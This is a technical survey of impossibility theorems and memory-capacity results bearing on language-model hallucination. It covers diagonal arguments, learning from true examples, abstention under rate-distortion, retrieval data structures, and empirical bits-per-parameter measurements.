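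Training can fail if an unlucky sample misses common questions, but with enough examples the probability of failure can also be as small as desired. Anyone who knows roughly how question lengths are distributed can calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance. Without that knowledge, some number is still sufficient, but nobody can determine it beforehand.

The training method in the proof is a lookup table, which Suzuki and colleagues call a rote memorizer. It stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, the table contains nearly all the short questions that users are likely to ask, and users rarely ask long ones. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty string as a hallucination if it is not an acceptable answer, but under the definition used here it is an abstention. The rote memorizer never states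 a falsehood, even with little data, and more data reduces the share of questions it leaves unanswered.

Suppose questions are written with an alphabet of 27 characters (the letters and a space), and slightly fewer than one in 200 is longer than 20 characters. The formula in the proof then requires about 10³⁴ examples to get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence. Today's training sets contain on the order of 10¹³ words.

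A better training method would not remove the problem in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues prove that below a certain number of examples, every training method has some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which it is wrong at least half the time on average. This threshold also grows exponentially with question length. They stress that real models do not need so much data, because language has patterns and their theorem assumes none.

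Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including its running time, rather than the diagonal argument. This seems right, but their theorem gives much weaker support for optimism, since it assumes clean data, unlimited storage and users whose questions follow the same distribution as the training set.

### Saying only true things and saying all of them

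The diagonal argument requires a model to answer every question. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a model that chooses what to say and only has to produce some new true statement. They point out that Xu and colleagues set a much harder task. It is easy to prove that a learner will fail to predict an arbitrary sequence of 0s and 1s, because the digits seen so far do not determine the next one.

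In their setting, the true statements form an infinite set K. The learner is given a list of candidate sets that includes K, but is not told which one is K. It can check whether any statement belongs to any candidate. It receives a growing random sample of statements from K and no false ones. The trained model should produce only new statements that belong to K, which Kalavasis and colleagues call consistency, and should be able to produce every unseen statement in K, which they call breadth.

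Consistency alone is always possible. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any such list of candidates, some algorithm eventually produces only new, true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the probability of failure falls exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the source of the examples.

An example with integers shows why breadth is harder. Suppose the true statements are either all the integers or all those from some lower limit upwards, where the limit may be 0 or any negative integer. The lowest example so far is −5. The model can safely produce new positive numbers, because they are true in every case. But the examples do not determine whether −6 is true. It is false if the limit is −5, but if there is no limit, a model that never goes below its lowest example will leave out infinitely many truths. More examples do not settle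 the matter, because any finite sample fits both "no limit" and some limit lower than all its numbers.

The general theorem uses identification in the limit, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A list of candidates is identifiable in the limit if some learner settles on the true candidate after finitely many examples and never switches. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that this is possible exactly when each candidate has a finite set of telltale statements, which a program can list, such that no smaller candidate contains them all. In the example, the set of all whole numbers has no such telltale set, so the list is not identifiable. Most interesting lists are not identifiable either, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for every non-identifiable list, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve both consistency and breadth.

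The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a model had both properties. The statements it could produce, together with the examples already seen, would be exactly K. For a model that writes one token at a time, a program can check whether the model could ever produce a given statement. A learner could therefore test statements one by one and find the first candidate that matched the model's range. This would identify K, which is impossible for such a list. Later work by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, extended the result beyond models for which a program can make this check.

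The impossibility disappears if the learner also sees statements labelled as false, and every possible statement eventually appears with its correct label. The learner can then achieve both properties for any list of candidates. In the example, seeing −6 labelled as false shows the learner that the limit is −5. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training supplies such labels. The comparison is loose, since human raters label only a tiny share of what a model could say.

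The conflict between consistency and breadth does not force a model to produce false statements, because it can give up some breadth instead. In practice, this means leaving out claims it cannot settle. The definitions are also strict, which limits their practical meaning. A model is inconsistent if it has any chance, however small, of producing even one false statement. Ordinary language models give every token a probability above zero, so unless unlikely tokens are cut off, they fail this test regardless of the theorems.

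Later results treat coverage and hallucination as matters of degree rather than all-or-nothing properties. Kleinberg and Fan Wei designed an algorithm that eventually produces no false statements and still covers a substantial fraction of the true ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every level of coverage and every rate of hallucination, some list of candidates allows that combination and nothing stricter. How much coverage a model must give up to avoid falsehoods therefore depends on the structure of what there is to know. It is not yet known when a model can gain coverage by tolerating more errors.

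### Learning from true examples alone

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) also give the learner only true examples, but they measure how often the finished model's statements are false. Their impossibility result applies to a learner that must choose its model from a fixed set, and a set of two is enough to prove it.

Suppose there are infinitely many statements of type A and infinitely many of type B. One model makes only type A statements, spread evenly over all of them, and another does the same for type B. In the first case, every type A statement is true but only a scattering of type B statements are. In the second case, the reverse holds. In both cases, half of the training examples are of each type. The scattered truths are such a small share of their type that a model choosing evenly among that type would practically never produce one. Yet they far outnumber the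 training examples, so the sample is unlikely to contain the same statement twice. Without repeats, the training examples look the same in both cases.

The learner therefore has to guess. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any learning rule and any number of examples, there is a case in which the rule picks the wrong model more than a third of the time. Every statement the wrong model makes is false, while the other model would have made no errors.

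This result depends on there being no safe choice, since neither of the two models can decline or repeat what it has seen. Wu and colleagues observe that a learner free to build any model can reproduce its training examples, which never produces a false statement but adds nothing new.

Wu and colleagues then ask when such an unrestricted learner can do better than repetition. The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the possible sets of facts, which is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. If this number is finite, a learner can keep the rate of false statements low and still produce a model at least as informative as the source of its examples. The learner keeps every candidate set of facts that contains all the examples. It then picks the most informative model that would rarely be wrong under any of those candidates.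 They acknowledge that this method takes too much computation to be practical.

With a VC dimension of d, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε grows roughly as d × ln(1/ε)/ε. This helps with facts that follow a pattern, because a few rules allow few combinations of true and false claims, but it helps little with random facts. If there is one claim about the birthday of each of a million strangers, any combination of the claims could be true, so the VC dimension is a million. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 460 examples per person, ignoring a constant factor. By then the learner has seen most of the birthdays that come up and has little left to infer.

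A learner restricted to a fixed set of models can fail even when there are only two possible sets of facts. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, two sets of 100 facts share one fact, and the training source repeats only that fact. A learner that must choose between a model of the first set and a model of the second will, in one of the two cases, choose wrongly at least half the time, and 99% of the wrong model's statements are false. The impossibility disappears if the examples are informative enough, meaning that the sets of facts that still fit them are so similar that a single available model would rarely be wrong under any of them.

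### Conflicts inside a model and the limits of induction

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle in how a model combines its internal parts, treating them as bidders in an auction who compete to shape the answer. Karpowicz lists four desirable properties: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the answer shows no more confidence than the parts supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows. The theorem is that no method can secure all four when the parts compete over a fact they all hold.

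A second version applies to parts that output probabilities. Suppose two parts assign a word probabilities of 50% and 90%, and that word comes next. Their log-losses are 0.69 and 0.11, which average 0.40. The average of the two probabilities is 70%, which has a log-loss of 0.36. Karpowicz treats such a difference in log-loss as confidence that the parts did not supply. It arises whenever the parts assign different probabilities to the word that occurs.

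This excess confidence need not make an answer false. In the example, the combined forecast favours the right word. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that an answer must be incorrect, or that every model or query must fail. In a third version, for the Transformer, the size of the gap depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts, and it can change while the output stays the same.

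Karpowicz's own example also allows a response that avoids the impossibility. A model knows that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not the result. It can say exactly that, which is truthful and uses everything it knows. The only drawback Karpowicz mentions is that users may find the reply unsatisfying.

Bowen Xu argues that hallucination is inevitable because of the problem of induction, and offers no new theorem. Xu illustrates the problem with the familiar example of a turkey that expects its daily feed until the day it is slaughtered. Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, a model contradicts facts in its training data, which further training can in principle correct. In the second, the model generalises wrongly to new cases, which no amount of past data can rule out. A second model trained to detect errors would not solve the problem, because it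 would also have to generalise.

The claim that the first kind is correctable assumes that the model has room for the facts, and the memory-based bounds cast doubt on that assumption. The argument about the second kind is sound, since any system that goes beyond its evidence may be wrong, but it does not show that the system must be confidently wrong. A turkey that says it will probably be fed tomorrow, for example, has made a reasonable forecast from its evidence.

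Bowen Xu responds to the suggestion that a model could abstain by arguing that nobody wants a machine that only looks up what it has memorized. Told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. But this example is a deduction from true premises, which carries no risk of error. The difficult cases arise when the evidence makes an answer likely without settling it. A system must then choose between a hedged answer, which is less useful, and a plain one, which will sometimes be false.

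### Assumptions and ways out

The table shows the conditions each argument depends on. The rote memorizer is the only positive result, so its last entry lists what would make that result fail.

| Argument | What it assumes | What it shows | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | The truth may be any computable function, and each question has one correct answer | For any list of models that a program can generate, some truth makes them all err infinitely often | A truth that comes from a fixed list of functions, or a model that declines when the evidence leaves the answer open |
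| Halting problem | The model must answer yes or no | Infinitely many errors about whether programs stop | Replying "I don't know" |
| Rote memorizer | Clean, plentiful data with the same distribution as users' questions | The probability of an unacceptable answer can be as small as desired | Too few examples, or a change in what users ask |
| Consistency and breadth | Only true examples, and candidate truths that no learner can identify in the limit | No model can avoid every false statement and also cover every true one | Partial coverage, or examples labelled as false |
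| Learning from a fixed set of models | Only true examples, and no option to decline | The learner may pick a model that is always wrong when another is always right | A safe model in the set, or limits on the possible facts together with free choice of model or informative examples |
| Auction of internal parts | Parts that compete over a shared fact or disagree about the outcome, and a chosen way of measuring their contributions | Four desirable properties cannot all hold | Parts that agree, a different measure, or an honest partial answer |
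| Open world | The future may differ from the past, and the system must generalise | Some generalisations will be false | Hedging, or declining when the evidence is weak |

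## Must lost information come out as a false answer?

A model that cannot store every fact must lose information, and Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that it must answer anyway. If the model may instead reply "I don't know", whether the lost information leads to false answers depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and on how much memory the model needs to keep track of which answers it has stored.

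### A memory with blanks

For codes that may leave blanks, information theorists use a measure called erasure distortion. A right symbol costs 0, a blank costs 1 and a wrong symbol costs infinity. Any code with a finite average distortion therefore makes no errors, and its distortion D is simply the share of blanks. For fair coin flips, *Erasure Multiple Descriptions* (2010) gives the rate-distortion function as 1 − D. For K equally likely answers it is

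R(D) = (1 − D) log₂ K

This agrees with the formula in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012), in which the penalty for a blank equals the number of bits in the answer.

The proof is shorter than the one for wrong answers. Every answer that appears in the reconstruction is right, so it leaves no uncertainty. A blank leaves at most log₂ K bits of uncertainty, and a share D of the answers are blank. The memory must hold the rest of the information about the answers.

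The simplest scheme, which stores a fraction 1 − D of the answers exactly and leaves the rest blank, reaches this limit. With 50 bits for 100 coin flips, no code that avoids errors can do better than recording 50 flips and leaving 50 blank.

A model can therefore avoid false answers however little memory it has, and with no memory it can decline every question. The model with 160 bits of memory, asked 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, can give the 48 answers it stores exactly, at 3.32 bits each, and decline the rest.

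A model that answers more questions than this must make some errors. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the error rate among the questions a model chooses to answer. With 160 bits, a model that answers 100 questions gets at least 27.5% of them wrong, and one that answers 250 gets at least 53.1% wrong. The maximum number of right answers still rises, from 48 to about 72 to 117, so a user who counts only right answers would want the model to answer more questions.

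The infinite penalty matters here because few people would consider a wrong answer infinitely worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses one point, as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence target of 50%. By the rate-distortion formula, the best use of 160 bits is then to answer about 63 questions and get about 6 of them wrong, for a net score of about 50 points, compared with 48 for exact storage. If a wrong answer loses three points, the best policy gets fewer than one answer in a thousand wrong.

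With a finite penalty, a model with nearly enough memory should never decline to answer. Under the one-point penalty, this holds once the memory exceeds 2.54 of the 3.32 bits that each fact needs. The best code then answers everything, and the missing information comes out entirely as wrong answers. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) derives the same pattern near zero distortion for blank answers with a much smaller penalty. With ten equally likely answers, its result covers blanks penalized less than a tenth as much as errors.

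### The cost of knowing which facts are stored

The figure of 48 depends on free addressing, which means that the model knows which questions it has stored without using any memory to record them. Suppose instead that the memory must also hold an exact list of those questions, which could be any of the 5,000. A list of m questions takes log₂(5,000 choose m) bits, and the answers take another 3.32m bits.

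- For 12 facts, the list takes 118.6 bits and the answers 39.9, or 158.5 bits in all.
- For 13 facts, the list takes 127.2 bits and the answers 43.2, or 170.4 bits in all.

Only 12 facts fit, a quarter of the earlier number, and the list takes up three quarters of the space. The model still makes no errors, but it now declines to answer 4,988 questions.

The list takes this many bits because the stored questions follow no pattern. If the designers decide in advance that the model will keep the answers to questions 1 to 48, and the training data include them all, the model needs no list. It can apply the rule "decline anything after question 48" and use all 160 bits for answers. A language model's training text follows no such plan, and chance largely determines which strangers' birthdays it mentions and how often.

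### Memories that answer every question

A memory can also save space by not keeping a list of the items it stores. In what computer scientists call the retrieval problem, a data structure must return the right value for every stored item but may return any value for other items. *ε-Cost Sharding* (2025) explains why this takes little space. Because any reply is allowed for other items, the structure does not have to identify the set of stored items, so the minimum space needed to store a set does not apply.

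*Tight Lower Bounds for Value-Dynamic Retrieval* (2026) includes a construction that stores m values of r bits each in slightly more than m × r bits. It resembles the filter that counts the positions where a fact's hash string and the memory string both have a 1, and in which that count is even for every stored fact. To store one bit per item, the builder chooses a memory string that makes the count even if the item's bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. Storing r bits per item takes r such strings. A query about an item that was never stored also gives an even or odd count for each string, so the answer looks like any other.

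To detect such queries, the structure must store something extra. The usual method, according to *Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025), is to store a random fingerprint for each item and accept a query only if the structure returns the right fingerprint. A 5-bit fingerprint lets 1 in 32 foreign items through by chance. A structure that stores both a fingerprint and a value for each item is a form of Bloomier filter, which *Bloomier Filters* (2008) introduces as a Bloom filter that stores values instead of only checking membership. For r-bit values, it needs r + log₂(1/ε) bits per item to return "not stored" for all but a share ε of foreign items, by the formula in *Adjacency Sketches in Adversarial Environments* (2023). The lossy dictionaries that Pagh and Rodler proposed in 2001 may also leave out some items they were meant to hold, much as a model may decline a question whose answer was in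 its training text.

The table compares five ways to use 160 bits on the 5,000 questions. It ignores small overheads and assumes that a model with no stored answer is right one time in ten.

| Use of 160 bits | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate answers to all 5,000 questions | 845 | 4,155 | 0 |
| 48 exact answers and no list | 543 | 4,457 | 0 |
| 48 exact answers, with the list supplied free | 48 | 0 | 4,952 |
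| 19 exact answers with 5-bit fingerprints | 35 | 140 | 4,825 |
| 12 exact answers with an exact list | 12 | 0 | 4,988 |

The second and third rows use the same stored answers. The 4,457 errors occur only because the 48 real answers can't be distinguished from the rest. Fingerprints remove about 97% of those errors but leave room for only 19 exact answers.

A network trained only on questions that have answers is in a similar position to a retrieval structure. Training penalises wrong replies to questions in the data, but it does not directly constrain replies to questions about people who are not in the data. The comparison is loose, because networks generalise from one question to another and may process unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones. Still, it suggests how a system could give fluent answers about people who are not in its training data without being biased towards false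 answers.

### Fewer falsehoods for less recall

A system that checks claims against its memory can assert only the claims it accepts and otherwise say "I don't know." In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) work out how much recall such a system must give up to reduce its false positives. They use the same closed world of random facts as Guo and Li. (Anxin Guo is an author of both papers. Gengze Xu is not the Xu who made the diagonal argument.)

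Let b be the number of bits per fact that the model's scores carry about which claims are true, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. In the limit where false claims vastly outnumber facts, Theorem 3.3 states that

f ≥ 2^(−(b + h(r))/r)

The bound follows from the cost formula of Guo and Li for accepting or rejecting claims. That cost can be rewritten as

r log₂(1/f) − h(r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − f))

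and it cannot exceed b. The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves r log₂(1/f) ≤ b + h(r), which rearranges to the theorem. Little is lost by dropping the term when f is small.

With 5 bits per fact and full recall, h(r) is 0 and the model must accept at least 1 in 32 false claims. With half recall, h(r) is 1, the exponent is −(5 + 1)/0.5 = −12, and the minimum falls to 1 in 4,096. The model can therefore reduce its false-positive rate by a factor of 128 by declining half of the facts it was taught.

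If someone chose in advance which half of the facts to drop, the model would have 10 bits for each remaining fact and would accept 1 false claim in 1,024. The theorem's minimum is four times lower because an ideal code can drop whichever facts are hardest to fit. Users who need particular facts may not benefit from this.

Raising a model's acceptance threshold does not always achieve this trade. At the log-loss optimum, a stricter threshold rejects every fact at once. For a model to reject half of the facts and almost all of the falsehoods, its memory must be organized for that purpose during training.

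### The false-positive rate and the share of false answers

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds low, but its effect depends on how many false claims there are. Suppose there are 1,000 false candidates for every fact. A model with full recall then accepts one true claim and, on average, one false claim per fact, so half of what it accepts is false. In general, if p is the share of candidate claims that are true, Bayes' rule gives

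share of accepted claims that are true = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Xu and colleagues use this formula in their analysis of calibration. If a model's scores are calibrated and it accepts only claims that score above 90%, at least 90% of the accepted claims are true. But calibration does not guarantee high recall. A model that gives every claim in the example a score of 1/1,001 is perfectly calibrated and needs no memory of the facts, but it accepts none of the claims, including the true ones.

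For an open question, the model can also compare candidate answers. Suppose each question has 1,000 wrong answers, the model accepts each one independently with a probability of 0.1%, and it replies only if it accepts exactly one candidate. If the model has stored the right answer, it always accepts that answer. In about 37% of these cases, it accepts no wrong answers and so replies correctly. Otherwise it declines, so it gives no false answers about people whose facts it has stored.

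If the model has stored nothing about the person it is asked about, every candidate answer is wrong. In about 37% of these cases, exactly one candidate passes, and the model states it as fact. All the false answers in this example are about such people, and the model lacks a record of which people it has stored information about.

### A finite price that grows with the number of claims

Guo and Li's conclusion that no useful memory is free of false positives applies in the limit where the set of plausible claims grows without end. For a finite set, the trade-off required to avoid false positives can be calculated.

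With 1,000 false candidates per fact, storing the facts exactly takes 11.4 bits per fact. Accepting one false claim per fact reduces this to 9.4 bits. The 2 bits saved are those needed to record which accepted claims are true. *Adjacency Sketches in Adversarial Environments* uses the same reasoning for its lower bound on Bloomier filters. It turns a filter into an exact dictionary and counts the bits that the conversion adds.

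Xu and colleagues also give a version of their bound for a finite number of claims. At full recall, it is

f ≥ (2^(−b) − p) / (1 − p)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 1,000 false candidates per fact, the bound reaches zero at about 10 bits, a little before the 11.4 bits at which errors can actually disappear. The bound is safe, but it is too weak to show that errors remain between those two figures.

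The next table compares the limit of Theorem 3.3 with values from Guo and Li's formula for a finite set. It assumes a memory of 5 bits per fact, many facts and ideal codes.

| Recall | Minimum false-positive rate, unlimited false claims | Minimum false-positive rate, 1,000 false claims per fact | Share of accepted claims that are false, 1,000 false claims per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 | 97% |
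| 90% | 1 in 67 | 1 in 70 | 94% |
| 75% | 1 in 215 | 1 in 233 | 85% |
| 50% | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 25,000 | 7% |
| 48% | 1 in 5,800 | 0 | 0% |

Declining a few facts barely reduces the share of accepted claims that are false. At 90% recall, nearly all accepted claims are still false. Most of the improvement comes as recall falls from 75% to 50%. At 48% recall, an ideal model can avoid accepting any false claims, even with less than half the memory needed to store the facts exactly.

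The storage needed for perfect reliability grows slowly with the number of false claims. Each doubling of that number adds one bit per fact at full recall and half a bit at half recall. Exact storage takes 21.4 bits per fact with a million false candidates per fact, and 31.3 bits with a billion. The storage needed does grow to infinity, as Guo and Li's proof requires, but a billionfold increase in false claims adds only about 30 bits per fact at full recall.

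Which case applies depends on the question. A question about a known person's birthday has 364 wrong answers, and recording the right one takes 8.5 bits. There is no obvious limit to the number of plausible names for nonexistent people or titles for papers nobody wrote. Declining questions about such people and papers is closer to the case where Guo and Li's limit applies.

### Ignorance by rule and ignorance of single items

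OpenAI's announcement *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori. This ignorance takes few bits to represent, because one rule, "decline questions in Māori", covers every such question. A policy of never giving a private person's date of birth takes similarly few bits, no matter how many people there are, but it also suppresses any birthdays the model does know.

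Identifying which individual facts a model lacks requires a record that grows with the number of facts it may be asked about. Suppose a model may be asked for the birthdays of a million people and stores half of them, chosen at random. An exact record of which birthdays it stores takes one bit per person, or a million bits. The 500,000 birthdays take about 4.3 million bits, so the record adds about a quarter to the storage needed. If the model stores only 10,000 birthdays, they take about 85,000 bits and the record takes about 81,000, which nearly doubles the storage needed.

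A model can replace the record of what it remembers with a rough rule, such as declining questions about people with unfamiliar names. The rule takes little memory, but it can lead the model to answer when it has forgotten a famous person's birthday and decline when it remembers an obscure person's. Guo and Li cite studies in which models allowed to abstain still stated falsehoods with confidence and refused questions they should have answered. A rough rule would produce both kinds of mistake, but so would poor training in a model with enough memory, so these studies do not show that limited memory is the cause.

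OpenAI's claim that hallucination is not inevitable holds, because limited memory never forces a system to state a falsehood if it may decline to answer. But the claim doesn't address how many questions the system can still answer. OpenAI also says in its announcement that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, which is consistent with the example of the calibrated model that stores nothing. But to be both reliable and useful about unrelated facts, a model needs memory for the answers and for some record of which answers it has. OpenAI's remark that a small model can know its limits therefore holds when a simple rule describes what the model doesn't know, but it gives little reason for confidence about unrelated facts such as strangers' birthdays.

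Guo and Li's claim that the best strategy under limited memory is neither to abstain nor to forget depends on log-loss. Under erasure distortion, which forbids wrong answers rather than the rejection of true facts, the best strategy is to abstain. Their claim that no later processing of the scores can improve the trade-off between recall and false positives still holds fully for a system that answers from its weights alone. A developer who wants fewer falsehoods about random facts from such a system must therefore give those facts more memory, accept more refusals, or make use of memory the system was wasting.

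## How many facts fit in a model?

Whether the memory bounds matter in practice depends on how many bits a real model's weights can hold. Researchers can't determine this number by inspecting the weights, so they train models on randomly generated data, whose entropy they know exactly, and measure how much of that entropy the trained model removes.

### Two bits per parameter for invented biographies

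Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented sets of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and the training text stated these facts in ordinary sentences. Apart from the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits. The model must also store which of 160 million possible names are in use, which adds about 4 bits per person when there are 10 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on these biographies alone. The versions had 1 million to 500 million parameters.

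To count the stored bits, Allen-Zhu and Li added up the model's log-loss on only the words that state facts. For example, a birth date with 67,200 equally likely values contains about 16 bits. If the trained model gives the right date a probability of one quarter, its log-loss is 2 bits, so it is counted as storing the other 14. They proved that, apart from small terms, the weights must hold at least the total this method gives.

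When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure. One pass through the training data can give a fact many exposures, since a large collection of web pages may state a well-known fact a million times.

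Changing the number format or design of the model often made little difference to how much it stored. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model stored about three quarters as much per parameter as an ordinary model, even though it used less than 9% of its parameters for each token.

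Models can't always use the bits they store. When the wording of the biographies varied, models that were then trained on questions about half of the people could also answer questions about the other half. When each person had a single fixed biography, models stored almost as many bits but could answer hardly any questions. The number of stored bits is therefore an upper limit on the information users can get from a model.

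Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The comparison depends on a judgement, rather than a measurement, that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge each on average.

### A higher figure for random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings, which contained no sentences or facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each string 704. They measured how much a model had memorized as the strings' total entropy minus the number of bits needed to encode them using the model's predictions. This amount rose as they added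 strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average information stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no information about the data.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits is probably due to the difference in tasks. Every token in a random string carries information, and the model only has to continue the string. With biographies, it must also learn how sentences work and connect a name with the right details in varied wordings, so the lower figure is a better guide for facts.

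Repetition mattered here too. Morris and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on every dataset, so each string appeared less often in the larger datasets. With 4 million strings, each appeared about 500 times, and the model they examined stored 18% less than its maximum. With 8 million, each appeared about 250 times, and the model stored 45% less than its maximum. They expect longer training would have reduced this shortfall.

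### From company records to Wikidata

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies. They split the table into triples of a company, an attribute such as the founding date, and its value. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of triples it could learn while still reproducing at least 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for each token. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters also predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

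They found the same pattern for Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion triples. By extending the line, they estimated that memorizing all of it would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A model that size would be more than 3,000 times as large as the largest one they tested.

The estimate also reflects short training more than lack of space. Its 67 parameters per triple could hold about 133 bits at 2 bits each, while specifying one of a billion equally likely values takes only about 30 bits. In Lu and colleagues' tests, capacity kept rising until about 1,000 training passes, and models trained for fewer than 35 passes memorized almost nothing accurately.

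### Width and the logarithm of the number of facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, challenge the view that parameters must grow in proportion to facts. Each of their facts links a subject and a relation to a randomly chosen object. There are three relations, so N facts involve N/3 entities, each of which is a single token. For each number of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could get every fact right. A network's width, d, is the number of values it uses to represent a token. They tuned the training carefully and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

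Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width needed followed the curve

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

When the number of facts is already large, doubling it adds only about 2 to the width. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grows roughly as the square of the width, so it grows far more slowly than the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may have substantially more capacity than earlier experiments indicated.

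A count of all the parameters leads to a different conclusion.

| Facts | Width needed | Embedding table's share of parameters | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The 49,920 answers contain about 700,000 bits, and the network has only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. To store all the answers, each of those parameters would have to hold about 152 bits, which is impossible for a 32-bit number. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has about 316,000 parameters and gains a row with every new entity.

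The logarithm in fact follows from a fixed number of bits per parameter. The table has about N/3 rows of d numbers, and the answers contain N log₂(N/3) bits. If each parameter holds b bits and the rest of the network is small, then

d ≈ (3/b) log₂(N/3)

With b = 2.18 and 49,920 facts, this gives a width of 19.3, close to the measured 19. Total parameters still grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues report 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets. In their statistical test, the data fit a curve that levels off but not one that keeps rising.

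In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the vocabulary 48-fold by using fewer entities and more relations. The width needed rose from 6 to about 45, because the embedding table was now too small to hold the facts and the rest of the network had to grow. By their formula for counting parameters, overall storage stayed between about 1.8 and 2.2 bits per parameter.

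Ordinary language models are closer to that second case. They have a fixed vocabulary and write most names with several tokens, so new facts add no rows to the table. If the number of layers is also fixed, the width must eventually grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues also cite a proof that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. By the same counting argument, each parameter would then need about √N bits, so the result cannot apply to large numbers of facts stored in 16-bit weights.

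The capacity of two bits per parameter depends on the model's design, however. OLMo-3, a newer design, needed a width of only 6 for 6,240 facts, compared with 14.3 for GPT-2. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter if OLMo-3 has separate embedding tables for input and output, or 5.3 if it uses one table for both.

Training also had a large effect. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the parameters needed outside the table grew roughly as N^1.5. Poor training can therefore be mistaken for a lack of space, as may also have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments with adapters.

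### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reasons in the opposite direction, from the facts a model recalls to its size. If each parameter holds a limited number of bits, a model that recalls many facts must have at least a certain size. Li wrote 1,400 questions, many of them about the founding years of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists, and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty using six reference models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and the top tier holds the questions that none of the six answers correctly. A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

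Li compared the scores of 93 open models with their known sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Sizes estimated from scores are rough, with a 90% band that extends about threefold in each direction. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals lower the estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

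The steady rise of 16 points is due in large part to how Li built the test. Among the five reference models of known size, each is on average about seven times as large as the one before. A model seven times as large should therefore master about one more tier, which is worth a seventh of the score, or 14 points. That alone implies about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size. But the test's design does not explain why models from 19 developers fall close to the same line, so size does predict which obscure facts a model can recall.

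This doesn't mean the models are full. At about 9 bits each, the 1,400 answers total fewer than 13,000 bits, which a tiny network could hold. Large models may also recall more because they learn a fact from fewer exposures. Li cites evidence that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts more effectively than models with 1 billion.

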